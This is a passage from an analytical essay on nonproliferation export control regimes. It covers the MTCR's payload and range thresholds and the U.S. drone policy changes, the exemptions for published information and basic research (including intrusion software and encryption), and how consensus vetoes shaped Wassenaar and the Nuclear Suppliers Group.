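Stewart credits the 1992 agreements with making the group functional, but has argued elsewhere that they were too narrow to address the risks of nuclear trade in general. On this view, governments relied on voluntary measures among like-minded suppliers because they did not want a quarrel over trade to endanger their priority, the indefinite extension of the NPT, which they achieved in 1995. Iraq's purchases support this criticism. The steel reached Iraq through a Saudi company and Dubai, and in 1990 an Iraqi intelligence officer recommended buying through South-East Asia, Argentina or Brazil, which were all outside the group at the time.

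A treaty open to every country might have covered more of these routes, but many governments would still have lacked the staff to enforce it. Germany was a member throughout and had a working licensing system, yet its officials approved the sale of missile equipment as dairy machinery. The regime failed to stop the Khan network, which supplied enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea before its exposure in 2003–04.

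## How the Missile Technology Control Regime sets and applies its thresholds

The nuclear suppliers' rules covered the materials and equipment for a bomb but not the rockets that could carry one. *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994) lists events that made American officials worry about rockets. South Korea tested a ballistic missile in 1978, Iraq tried to buy retired rocket stages from Italy in 1979, India tested a space rocket in 1980, and a formerly German firm tested a rocket in Libya in 1981. In 1987 the United States, Britain, Canada, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan set up the MTCR.

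A rocket that can launch a satellite can also carry a warhead, so the regime's members set their thresholds by performance rather than by the stated purpose of a sale. Their strictest controls apply to any unmanned system that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, quotes Richard Speier, one of the American negotiators, as explaining that 500 kilograms was the mass of a fairly crude nuclear weapon and 300 kilometres was the distance that would matter in the most compact regions where a country might use one.

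### Category I and Category II

Category I consists of complete systems above the threshold, their main parts and the factories that make them. The systems include ballistic missiles, space rockets, cruise missiles and drones. The parts include rocket stages, engines, guidance sets and re-entry vehicles, which protect a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere.

Under the MTCR guidelines, governments apply "a strong presumption to deny" Category I exports, whatever the buyer wants them for. Most other export control regimes have no such presumption, as the Arms Control Association's *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* points out. A government may approve a sale only on rare occasions, and it must first get binding undertakings from the buyer's government and take responsibility for ensuring that the buyer uses the item only as stated. It may never approve the sale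 of a factory for making Category I items.

A system that contains a Category I part is also Category I, unless the part cannot be removed or copied. For example, officials have to treat a small weather rocket as Category I if it contains the guidance set of a large missile.

Category II covers other equipment, materials and technology that could help to build such missiles. Most of these items also have other uses. Officials judge each sale case by case, considering the buyer's missile and space programmes, how much the item would add to them, and the risk that terrorists might get it. If the item could contribute to a delivery system for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, the buyer's government must promise not to modify, copy or resell it without consent.

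The original guidelines concerned only nuclear weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had designed missile warheads for chemical and biological agents, which can weigh much less than 500 kg. In 1992 and 1993 the members extended the presumption of denial to any missile or listed item that a government judges to be meant for delivering such weapons. They also began requiring licences for missiles with a range of 300 km or more, whatever their payload.

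### Why range and payload go together

A missile has no single range, because it flies farther with a lighter warhead. Suppose a manufacturer builds a rocket that weighs 1,000 kg empty, holds 2,000 kg of propellant and expels its exhaust at 2,200 metres per second. Two formulas give its approximate range:

- Final speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass when the propellant has gone)
- Range = final speed² ÷ 9.81, the acceleration due to gravity in metres per second squared

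The second formula assumes a 45-degree trajectory over flat ground. Both ignore air resistance, and the first also ignores the speed that the rocket loses to gravity while its engine is firing. A real rocket would therefore fly less far, but the pattern would be the same:

| Payload | Final speed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 800 kg | 1,644 m/s | 275 km |
| 500 kg | 1,864 m/s | 354 km |
| 400 kg | 1,952 m/s | 388 km |

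The manufacturer could truthfully advertise the rocket as carrying 800 kg for 275 km, which is below the 300 km range threshold, or 400 kg for 388 km, which is below the 500 kg payload threshold. The rocket is in Category I either way, because it can carry 500 kg for 354 km. A licensing officer therefore needs the rocket's masses and engine data as well as the advertised figures.

A drone can carry more cargo on a shorter flight because it needs less fuel. Suppose a drone can lift 700 kg of fuel and cargo together and flies 3 km on each kilogram of fuel. Its maker advertises it as carrying 200 kg for 1,500 km. For a 300 km flight it needs only 100 kg of fuel, which leaves 600 kg for cargo. If the airframe has room for that much, the drone is in Category I.

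### Condor II and other abandoned missiles

The usual example of the regime's success is the Condor II, a ballistic missile that Argentina was developing with Egypt and Iraq. President Carlos Menem cancelled a contract with the Consen Group, a network of European companies, in late August 1990. By November he had officially ended the programme, according to a CIA report cited by FAS. The Argentine air force fought to keep control of the missile, and Argentina did not hand over the last "missing" parts until 1993, according to *Argentina Abolishes Missile Program With Iraq* (Los Angeles Times, 1993).

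The MTCR was only one reason the programme ended. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) says that the new regime and the collapse of Iraqi funding both impeded the flow of expertise and money to the programme. Menem cancelled the contract in the month Iraq invaded Kuwait, after which Iraq could hardly have remained a partner. The United States also pressed Argentina to end the programme and offered it computer and nuclear technology in return. When Argentina gave up the parts, its defence minister said that the country would soon need a great deal of foreign technical help. Export controls may therefore have both made the missile harder to build and given Washington something to offer in return for abandoning it.

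Spector credits diplomacy based on MTCR standards with several other successes. Brazil ended two missile programmes, Taiwan and South Africa gave up space rockets that could have become missiles, several East European states scrapped missiles they had, and Libya agreed in 2003 to do the same. He concedes that outside factors, including changes of government, the Soviet collapse and a desire for closer ties with the West, helped in virtually every case. In his view, the regime gave diplomats a standard to press for when these opportunities arose. South Korea's 2001 agreement with the United States supports this, since it kept the range of South Korean missiles below 300 km, although the two governments later raised the limit.

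Spector counts China's 1992 decision not to send two types of missile to Pakistan as a success, but this example is less convincing than his others. He also quotes two former American officials who wrote that China promised in 1992, 1994, 1998 and 2000 to halt missile exports, while Chinese firms kept supplying missile technology to Pakistan and other countries.

### Missiles that spread anyway

Spector considers the missile programmes of Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and, before it joined the MTCR, India to be the most serious setbacks. By 2018 North Korea had demonstrated a missile that could reach the western United States, some 8,000 km away. Iran and North Korea helped each other in secret, and MTCR members had no licensing power over transfers between them. Companies in China supplied both countries. One Iranian missile probably came from a North Korean design that was itself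 based on Soviet technology.

The countries that gave up their missiles mostly depended on Western suppliers and wanted better relations with Western governments. North Korea and Iran had other suppliers and much less to gain from pleasing Washington. Because the same countries were exposed to both refused exports and political pressure, it is difficult to tell which did more to end their missile programs.

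Knox (2017) tried to measure the regime's effect in *The State Of The Missile Technology Control Regime*, a student paper at the University of Pennsylvania. He compiled data on every country's ballistic missiles as of May 2017, examined how missiles had spread over time, globally and by region, and concluded that the MTCR had slowed the spread. A slowdown after 1987 would be expected if the MTCR worked, but other changes in the regime's early years could also have caused it, since the Cold War ended and Argentina, Brazil and South Africa joined the NPT in that period.

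Spector emphasises that the great majority of states have neither weapons of mass destruction nor Category I missiles. This is also weak evidence, since most of them may never have wanted such missiles.

### What sanctions add

The MTCR has no penalties. When Spector wrote in 2018, the strongest measures against North Korea and Iran came from the UN Security Council and the United States. The Security Council had in effect prohibited all sales to either country of goods on the MTCR list, whereas the MTCR guidelines leave that decision to the exporting government. The Council also required states to inspect cargo going to or from North Korea. The United States sanctioned Chinese firms in 2003 and 2004 for helping Iran's missile programme, and others in 2017 for helping North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes.

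The regime's clearest contribution to these measures was its list, which the Security Council used to define what nobody could sell. American law also gives non-members a reason to follow the regime's guidelines. Israel has promised the United States that it will follow them, which exempts it from possible American sanctions. Some of the restraint shown by non-members may therefore be due to American penalties rather than the MTCR's example. Even together, these measures did not stop the Iranian and North Korean programmes from advancing.

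### How large drones outgrew the 1987 threshold

In 1987, the members put drones under the same limits as missiles. Thirty years later, firms and armed forces were using large, slow drones for many purposes other than delivering nuclear weapons, but any drone that could carry 500 kg for 300 km was still in Category I. Ford (2020), in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, defended a policy change he had helped make as an assistant secretary of state. He argued that even the wisest rules work less well over time if they depend on fixed technical parameters. Computing-power thresholds in AI controls have the same problem.

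In March 2018 the United States proposed that members treat drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as Category II, with cruise missiles excluded. Members discussed the proposal at five meetings of technical experts, two meetings of another working forum and two full plenaries. The United States revised it several times, but the MTCR decides by consensus and some members would not agree.

On 24 July 2020 the United States adopted the 800 km/h rule for its own exports. Ford argued that a presumption can be overcome, like the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial. Officials would still review each sale and refuse to export factories. The argument works well for an individual sale with unusual circumstances, but a policy covering a whole class of drones is harder to reconcile with the guidelines' words "only on rare occasions".

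The Commerce Department wrote the change into its licensing rules in January 2021, and President Biden kept it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. In January 2025, Biden went further with a memorandum that allowed more exports of Category I missiles, drones and space rockets to partners with strong export controls, the Arms Control Association reported. Part of the memorandum brought the United States closer to the regime's guidelines, because the country had for years applied a stricter standard than their presumption of denial, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

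In September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, cites a Reuters report that this would clear the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers. The propeller-driven Reaper flies well below 800 km/h, so the 2020 policy should already have removed the presumption against selling it, and the old threshold was evidently not the only obstacle.

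The 2025 policy also departs further from the text of the guidelines, which exempt manned aircraft and no others.

The American changes of 2026 were more modest. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) lets exporters send some drones to certain allies without an individual licence, provided that the drone cannot carry 500 kg for 300 km. It covers drones that fly 300 km or more, and crop-spraying drones that hold more than 20 litres. The Commerce Department expected the whole rule to eliminate only 30 licence applications a year.

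In August the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department's licensing office, raised the flight-time threshold for separate national-security controls on drones from 30 minutes to three hours. Missile controls still apply to any drone with a range of at least 300 km, according to Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs*. The 2026 rules therefore eased controls on drones below the Category I threshold, while the 2020 and 2025 policies changed how the United States treats drones above it.

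China, which is not an MTCR member, announced its own revision of drone export controls in October 2026. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the revision tightens controls on some higher-risk drone items and eases exports of products now common in civilian use. The changes take effect on 18 November.

### Whether the drone changes weaken the regime

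Ford defends the changes by arguing that slow drones are poorly suited to delivering a nuclear weapon, and that the old rule gave the market to sellers outside the regime who were less careful about their customers. CSIS analysts supported the 2025 change in *MTCR Reform* on the simpler ground that drones are aircraft. A separate CSIS article, *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies*, partly blames American policy for South Korea's decision to turn to Russia for space-rocket technology.

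An American official named China and Turkey as competitors in 2025, but the argument about outside sellers fits China better because Turkey belongs to the MTCR. Foreign sales mean that a buyer refused by the United States may still get drones, but they don't prove that adding American drones is harmless, especially if the American ones are better.

Critics warn that easier exports could fuel regional wars and undermine arms control, according to The Annapurna Express's *Trump to reinterpret 1987 missile treaty to sell heavy attack drones abroad*. The danger of regional wars is a serious objection to selling armed drones, but the MTCR is meant to limit the means of delivering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Washington Institute favoured the 2025 change but noted that it was still unclear whether the administration would set principles for which drones to sell and to whom.

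The stronger objection is to how the United States made the change. After failing to persuade the other members, it reinterpreted the rule by itself, and any of them can now do the same. Russia, for example, could decide that the presumption of denial does not apply to a missile it wants to sell to a partner. Some American analysts already want to go beyond drones. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* argues that the United States should also supply selected countries with more capable missiles, and that the regime needs more radical reform to overcome the presumption of denial.

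Ford's case is persuasive when limited to slow drones, because the 1987 threshold treats a cargo drone like a cruise missile. A common rule based on speed would have corrected this without leaving each government to decide which Category I systems deserve an exception. Members are now less likely to agree on such a rule. SIPRI (2022) reported that Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a fellow member, had made consensus in the MTCR even harder to reach.

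## Exemptions for published information and basic research

Wassenaar, the NSG and the MTCR control technology as well as goods, but all three exempt published information and basic scientific research from their technology controls. A British toolmaker that needs a licence to ship a precise lathe also needs one to email a foreign customer the unpublished instructions for building it. If the instructions have already appeared in a magazine, the toolmaker can usually send them without a licence.

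### What the Wassenaar notes exempt

The exemptions are in general notes at the front of the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022). Under the General Technology Note, members control technology that is "required" to develop, produce or use a listed item. "Required" means only the technology "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance. For the lathe, that might include a method of correcting positioning errors to less than a micrometre, but not the instructions for painting the casing.

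The note exempts three kinds of information:

- Technology "in the public domain", which means that it "has been made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination".
- Basic scientific research, which is work done mainly to learn fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective".
- The minimum information needed for a patent application.

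In export controls, "in the public domain" refers to access, and the definition expressly disregards copyright. This differs from copyright law, where the term describes a work that nobody owns. A new engineering textbook is therefore in the public domain for export purposes, even though photocopying it may be illegal.

The General Software Note also exempts software in the public domain, software that shops sell to anyone from stock and that users can install without much help, and the minimum code needed to run or repair an item already approved for export.

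The munitions list has the same three exemptions for technology, but its software entry has none of its own. The General Software Note appears with the dual-use list but refers to "the Lists" in the plural, so it is unclear whether published military software is exempt.

### How the nuclear and missile lists differ

The NSG's dual-use list appears in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), and the missile list is the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024). Both define "in the public domain" and "basic scientific research" almost exactly as Wassenaar does, but their exemptions are not the same:

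| | Wassenaar dual-use list | NSG dual-use list | MTCR list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published technology | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Basic scientific research | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Minimum information for a patent application | Exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| Published software | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt only if general-purpose and mass-market |
| Retail software | Exempt, except for information security | Exempt | Exempt only if general-purpose and mass-market |

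The difference over patents probably matters little, since patent offices eventually publish most applications. The MTCR's rule on software matters more. If an engineer posts a free program for guiding a large missile, the program stays under control even though anyone can download it, because it is not general-purpose, mass-market software. But the MTCR treats algorithms as a form of technology, and published technology is exempt. The engineer could therefore send a journal article explaining the algorithm without a licence, but would need one to send the program.

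NSG and MTCR members control technology only as far as their own legislation permits. Wassenaar members have a similar understanding about intangible technology, such as advice given by telephone, according to a list published by the Australian Government (2010). An early EU list, reproduced by EU Monitor, limited technology controls to tangible forms, so an engineer could apparently describe a drawing over the telephone without the licence an exporter needed to post it.

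### Four cases

An official applying the Wassenaar notes has to ask whether the information is required for a listed item, whether it is already available without restrictions on passing it on, and, if not, whether it is basic research or part of a patent application. For example, the information might be a toolmaker's method of correcting positioning errors, which is required for a listed lathe.

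Once a journal has published a method for building a more accurate lathe, the method is in the public domain, even if the journal charges for access and owns the copyright. On a strict reading, the author needs a licence to email the draft to a colleague abroad before publication. The method is not yet public, and the research does not count as basic because it had a practical aim.

The toolmaker needs a licence to send its unpublished production manual abroad, except for any pages that only repeat a textbook. Giving copies to hundreds of customers would not make the manual public if they all had to keep it confidential. If an employee leaked it onto an open website, later readers could argue that it was in the public domain, since the definition does not require the owner's consent. The employee could still be punished for the leak.

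Source code posted online is exempt if anyone can download it and pass it on. The GNU Project, which develops free software, interprets the Wassenaar text this way, though it warns that no lawyer has checked its interpretation. Code in a repository open only to approved users would not qualify.

Information in a paid database can still be in the public domain, because a price limits who reads it but does not stop readers from passing it on. American rules count subscriptions among the ways to publish. If subscribers have to sign a confidentiality agreement, however, the contents are not in the public domain. Many databases sell to anyone but forbid customers to redistribute the contents. The definition of "in the public domain" disregards such a ban if it rests on copyright. If the ban is a separate contractual promise, it may count as a restriction, and national officials would have to decide.

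### What publication changes

Once the information is published, the control list no longer covers it, whatever the destination and whoever sends it later. The lathe itself remains controlled, as does any unpublished advice that the toolmaker's engineers might give a customer struggling with the published method. Other laws can still restrict published information. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* warns American researchers that they may need a licence to send even public information to a country under sanctions.

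The regime texts do not settle whether publishing can itself be an unlawful export. The exemption covers information that "has been made available", and the manual has not been made available until someone uploads it. On one reading, uploading it sends controlled technology abroad and needs a licence. On another, the manual becomes public at the same moment that foreigners can read it, so nothing controlled leaves the country. The answer depends on national law, so a cautious firm would ask its licensing office before publishing.

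### The American rules and NSDD-189

The US Commerce Department's rules exclude published information from control. Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available* reproduces the main provisions, which also exclude patents, what students learn in ordinary university courses, and the results of "fundamental research". The rule on publication covers only unclassified information, so leaking a military secret does not exempt it.

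The idea of fundamental research comes from National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan signed in September 1985, the same month that the Pentagon published its white paper on Soviet acquisitions. The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, defines fundamental research as "basic and applied research in science and engineering" whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development.

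The directive applies to federally funded research at universities, colleges and laboratories. The funding agency must decide whether the work should be classified before awarding a grant, and review its grants periodically afterwards. If the agency does not classify the work, it cannot restrict how researchers conduct or report it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

That exception could be large, because export control laws are statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* argued that although universities had greeted the directive and its cover memorandum with relief, the documents left a loophole for further controls.

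Later administrations kept the policy but had to keep restating it. Rice (2001), in *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD-189*, wrote as national security adviser that the directive would remain in effect while the government reviewed its export controls. In June 2008 the Defense Department told its agencies not to restrict unclassified fundamental research, after complaints that such restrictions had increased since the attacks of 2001, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*. The department later issued a nearly identical memorandum, and the federation could not tell why. The repetition suggests that lower-level officials were still adding restrictions, or at least that universities feared they would.

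"Fundamental research" is broader than the regimes' "basic scientific research" because it includes applied work. Suppose an American university is developing a more accurate lathe and plans to publish everything it learns. Its unpublished results can qualify as fundamental research, but they would not be basic research under the Wassenaar definition because the project has a practical aim. Wassenaar members implement the lists at national discretion, so the United States can apply the broader test at home without the other members' agreement.

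The exemption is especially important for foreign students and staff. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Without the exemption, a foreign doctoral student could need a licence to work on a university project. Stanford University's *Fundamental Research* (2021) explains that NSDD-189 was meant to free fundamental research from deemed export restrictions, but that a project can lose this protection if it accepts limits on publication. If a company paying for the lathe project can veto the resulting article, the university may need a licence before it shows the student the method. Universities therefore have a strong reason to refuse such contracts.

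The State Department has separate rules for military technology. In June 2015, it and the Commerce Department proposed new definitions, with the State Department's proposal covering "public domain" and the products of fundamental research. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* acknowledges that the final rules dealt with only some of the terms the two departments needed to harmonise.

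### The EU's version

EU law copies the regimes' notes more closely. The EU control list is Annex I to Regulation 2021/821. The 2025 edition followed the Wassenaar list of December 2024, the NSG list of July 2024 and the MTCR list of March 2024, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025).

Because the EU merged several lists into one, its exemptions do not always match those of the regime an item came from. An older edition of the EU list, reproduced by EU Monitor, has one technology note for specifically nuclear items and another for everything else, and only the second exempts patent information. An EU exporter can therefore rely on the patent exemption for missile technology, although the MTCR's own list does not include one.

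The EU notes exempt "basic scientific research", a narrower category than the American one. A Dutch engineer trying to build a more accurate lathe would therefore have a weaker claim to share unpublished results than an American doing the same work.

### Encryption software

Governments have been less willing to exempt encryption, which hides the content of messages from anyone without the key. Wassenaar's General Software Note exempts information-security software if it has been published, but not simply because it is sold at retail. A company that sells an encryption program in shops may therefore need a licence, unless another part of the list releases it, while a volunteer who publishes an equivalent program for free does not need one.

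The United States closed part of this gap by excluding certain encryption software from its own rule on published information. It is also stricter about retail software, most of which Wassenaar does not control. American rules control this software but give exporters a standing permission to send it to most countries. The permission does not cover a short list of destinations, according to a February 2026 copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile.

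### Intrusion software

The exemptions caused particular trouble when Wassenaar's members tried to control hacking tools. By most accounts, members added "intrusion software" to the list in 2013 to restrict sales of surveillance technology to repressive governments, and security researchers protested that the wording also covered their defensive work. The United States reportedly proposed a rule in 2015 to implement the entries, dropped it after heavy criticism, and helped negotiate narrower wording, which members adopted in 2017.

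The 2022 list defines intrusion software as software designed to evade monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective measures. It must also extract data, alter data, or make a program run instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers and reverse-engineering tools.

The list controls the technology for developing intrusion software and the equipment and software used to create, deliver or command it, but not intrusion software as such. Members could therefore require a licence for the system that a surveillance company sells to a police force without requiring one for every piece of malicious code that crosses a border.

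The control on technology was the part that affected researchers. Suppose a researcher in Berlin finds a flaw in a web browser made by an American company. To prove the flaw is serious, she writes a short program that escapes the browser's protections and runs her own instructions, which makes it intrusion software. She then writes to the company explaining how the program works, so that its engineers can fix the flaw. Without a special exemption, her explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software, and she would need a German export licence to send it.

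Neither of the general exemptions would help her. Her work has a practical aim, so it is not basic research, and a confidential email is not publication. She would need a licence to report the flaw responsibly to the company, but not to post the details online, where criminals could see them before the company had fixed the browser.

The 2022 list solves this by exempting "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response". The second exemption covers sharing necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for repairing the damage. National authorities can still check that a researcher claiming either exemption is entitled to it. A separate note exempts software that only delivers updates, provided the computer's owner or administrator has authorised them and the result is not itself an intrusion tool.

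These exemptions cover technology, but not the software used to create or control intrusion software. The Berlin researcher may still need a licence to send a colleague in Brazil her private tool for generating such programs. She may also need one to explain a technique to him if neither is trying to get a particular flaw fixed. But if she has already posted the tool online for anyone to use, the public-domain exemption applies.

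The general exemptions depend on whether information is public or basic, so members had to write an exemption based on purpose. Purpose is harder to check, because the same description of a flaw helps a company repair its browser and helps an intelligence service break into it. Officials therefore have to look at who receives the description and why.

### Why governments exempt published knowledge

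The most practical reason for the exemption is that controlling published information would achieve very little. If the toolmaker's method is in a library, engineers at a foreign arms factory can read it there. Requiring a licence to post a photocopy abroad would burden honest exporters without keeping the method from the factory.

There is also a principled objection to controlling what scientists may tell one another, and in the United States it is a legal objection too, because the First Amendment protects speech. NSDD-189 adds the national-interest argument that American science is strong because researchers exchange ideas freely. The damage that secrecy did to Soviet research gives this argument some support, but doesn't show that every restriction on publication would do similar harm.

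The main objection to these exemptions is that publishing useful knowledge does not make it harmless. Most of the documents that Soviet collectors acquired were open literature. However, NSDD-189 relied on a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, chaired by Dale Corson, which found that universities and open scientific communication had contributed only a little to Soviet acquisitions of American technology. These facts are compatible because the documents the collectors valued most were mostly unpublished.

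The same reassurance may not hold in other fields. The Congressional Research Service (2003) reported that the attacks of 2001 and a series of publications, including one showing that scientists could create poliovirus artificially, had increased concern about openly publishing federally funded research. Enriching uranium takes uranium and a very large plant, and export controls can still restrict both after the method is published, but making a virus from published instructions may take only materials and equipment that many ordinary laboratories have. The public-domain exemption is therefore safest when the knowledge is useless without scarce goods, and riskiest when the published information is itself the working product, as with software or an open AI model.

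Governments could narrow the exemption by continuing to control specialised software after its release, as the MTCR does. They could then punish someone who knowingly sends a missile-guidance program to a weapons factory, but they could not stop the factory from downloading it. To prevent that, they would have to act before publication. NSDD-189 lets American agencies do this for research they fund, by classifying it at the outset. For privately funded work, governments would need something closer to a licence to publish, to which the free-speech objections would be strongest.

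Without such a rule, the owner of unclassified technology can usually end the control by publishing the technology. Export controls on industrial know-how have still worked tolerably well, largely because companies have their own reasons to keep it secret. For example, a toolmaker that has spent years learning to build a better lathe does not want its competitors to learn how.

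## What the consensus rule does to a regime

The regimes take nearly all their collective decisions by consensus. When members disagree, the existing arrangement continues, so the rule favours governments that are content with it. In 2017, for example, any Wassenaar member could have kept the flawed wording on intrusion software in force by refusing the correction.

### Three kinds of veto

| Veto over | Regimes | Result if one member objects |
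|---|---|---|
| Another member's exports | CoCom only | The sale should not go ahead |
| Changes to the lists and rules | All | The old text stays in force |
| New members | All | The applicant stays out |

CoCom's veto over exports favoured the strictest member, usually the United States. The veto over list changes can favour either lenient or strict members. A government that wants to keep selling a new machine freely can stop the others from listing it, and a cautious government can keep an obsolete item on the list after everyone else has lost interest in controlling it.

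Unanimity is also harder to reach in a larger group. If each member independently accepts a proposal with a probability of 99 per cent, the chance that it passes is 0.99 multiplied by itself once for each member:

| Members | Chance of passing if each accepts 99% of proposals | If each accepts 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (CoCom at the end) | 84% | 42% |
| 42 (Wassenaar) | 66% | 12% |
| 48 (Nuclear Suppliers Group) | 62% | 9% |

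In practice, members' objections are not independent. Twenty-six of Wassenaar's 42 members belong to the European Union. If those 26 always took the same position, a proposal would need only 17 separate approvals, as in CoCom, and its chance of passing would return to 84 per cent.

Under a consensus rule, a single member with a lasting quarrel can block most proposals. If 41 members accept everything and the 42nd accepts one proposal in ten, only 10 per cent of proposals pass, although the average member accepts 98 per cent of them. Removing several of the 41 would not raise that share. Size matters mainly because a larger group is more likely to include such a member.

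Some governments will also drop an objection if they would be alone in making it, and some will keep quiet about their doubts while another government objects. Both seem to have happened when the Nuclear Suppliers Group considered India.

### Russia's vetoes since 2022

Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025) reports that Russia has consistently vetoed additions to the Wassenaar list since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The European Commission (2025) put it more mildly, saying that the regimes agreed only a limited number of changes in 2024 because of Russia's behaviour.

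Wassenaar does not publish failed proposals, so the public evidence on what Russia blocked comes mostly from Western governments and their lawyers. The best guide is the controls the EU later adopted without Wassenaar's agreement. *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (Ghebregergis, Lorello and Agius, 2026) reports that these included controls on quantum technology, equipment for making and testing chips, integrated circuits and some industrial 3D printers.

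Russia has an obvious reason to object to new Wassenaar entries, because the EU normally copies them into its own control list and its sanctions forbid the sale to Russia of anything on that list. By accepting a new entry, Russia would help extend the sanctions against itself. An analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), summarised in WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024), concluded that Russia also values membership because it brings international status and lets Russia stop proposals that could harm its interests.

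Wassenaar members have still agreed on less contentious changes. At their plenary in Vienna on 3–4 December 2025, they updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They also removed some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that they no longer considered militarily significant (*Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes*, 2025). The statement does not mention any blocked proposals.

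Many of the recent changes loosened controls. For one common class of industrial laser, the power threshold rose from one kilowatt to two, as the National Law Review reported. Russia had little reason to veto such changes, though they do not necessarily let it buy the goods, because the EU has a separate list of items banned for Russia. The Australia Group, to which Russia does not belong, significantly tightened its control on machines that make DNA, lowering the threshold from chains longer than 1,500 bases to chains longer than 500. This is only one example, but it fits the view that Russia's veto is the main obstacle to stricter controls in Wassenaar.

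Russia also appears to be keeping new members out. Montenegro, a NATO member, began trying to join Wassenaar about ten years ago, and its government says it has met all the conditions. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025) quotes a government document saying that Russia "has been obstructing the process of accepting new members for some time". The Russian embassy did not respond to Radio Free Europe's questions about Montenegro. The European Commission reported that one participating country, which it did not name, had blocked Albania's application too. At the December 2025 plenary, members only "reviewed the progress" of applications.

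Keeping these two countries out probably does little to weaken the controls, since an outsider can adopt the lists in its own law. Montenegro's legislation already refers to them, and in October 2025 both countries declared that they would follow the Australia Group's rules without being members, according to the European Studies Unit (2025) at the University of Liège. But as outsiders they do not receive the members' confidential notices of refused sales. A buyer whom Italy has turned down could try Montenegro next, and Montenegrin officials might not know about the refusal.

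### How India won a waiver but not membership

In July 2005 President Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed to cooperate on civil nuclear energy. India was outside the NPT and would not open its weapons plants to inspection, so the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule on full-scope safeguards barred most nuclear exports to it. To change that, the United States had to persuade all 45 countries then in the group.

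A first round of talks in August 2008 ended without agreement. When the members met again in Vienna in early September, Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the opposition. They wanted the waiver to exclude technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, and to end if India tested another nuclear weapon. India insisted on a "clean" exemption, with no such conditions.

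The American campaign combined pressure with careful drafting. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice telephoned foreign officials throughout the talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*. On 5 September India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly repeated India's voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests. Varadarajan (2008), who reported on the negotiations, writes that the six governments welcomed the statement but still wanted to make the waiver conditional on the moratorium.

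In the final text, the waiver is "based on the commitments and actions" Mukherjee had described. Governments that wanted a condition could read one into this phrase, while India could point out that the text did not require trade to stop after a test. A separate negotiation helped the United States on enrichment. Members were already discussing limits on all sales of enrichment technology, and many expected these to exclude countries outside the NPT, so there was less need for a special ban in the waiver.

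The opposition then shrank. The Arms Control Association names Austria, Ireland and New Zealand as the last to give way, while Pacific Forum (2019) names only Austria and Ireland and says that China had reportedly encouraged them. Bush reportedly spoke to President Hu Jintao before the third day of talks, and the Chinese delegation did not attend that day. After three hours, Germany, the chair, announced a consensus. One diplomat told Reuters that the decision met with "complete silence" and that many present had felt pressured by the Americans.

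The waiver would now be at least as hard to remove as it was to obtain, because a single government could prevent the group from ending it. Each member could still stop its own sales. New Zealand said it expected the exemption to become void if India tested a weapon, but *India NSG Exemption* (2008), which sets out the terms, provides only for consultations if a member thinks they are needed.

India applied for full membership in May 2016, and Pakistan applied within days. *Nuclear Suppliers Divided on Indian Bid* (Kimball 2016) quotes a letter in which US Secretary of State John Kerry asked doubtful members to "agree not to block consensus on Indian admission". China objected even to a formal discussion of individual applications and argued that an applicant had to be in the NPT. But the members' 2001 guidance makes compliance with the treaty one factor to consider, and France was a founding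 member before it joined the NPT. The plenary in Seoul that June ended without agreement.

Hibbs (2024) explains in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* that China would not accept India without opening a way for Pakistan, which buys Chinese reactors. Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who had chaired the group, worked with American officials on criteria that could apply to any future applicant. One government objected to his proposal on procedural grounds, and others thought it favoured India over Pakistan. Some officials also feared that whichever country joined first would veto the other. Members could make the newcomer promise not to, but that would suspend the consensus rule for one country.

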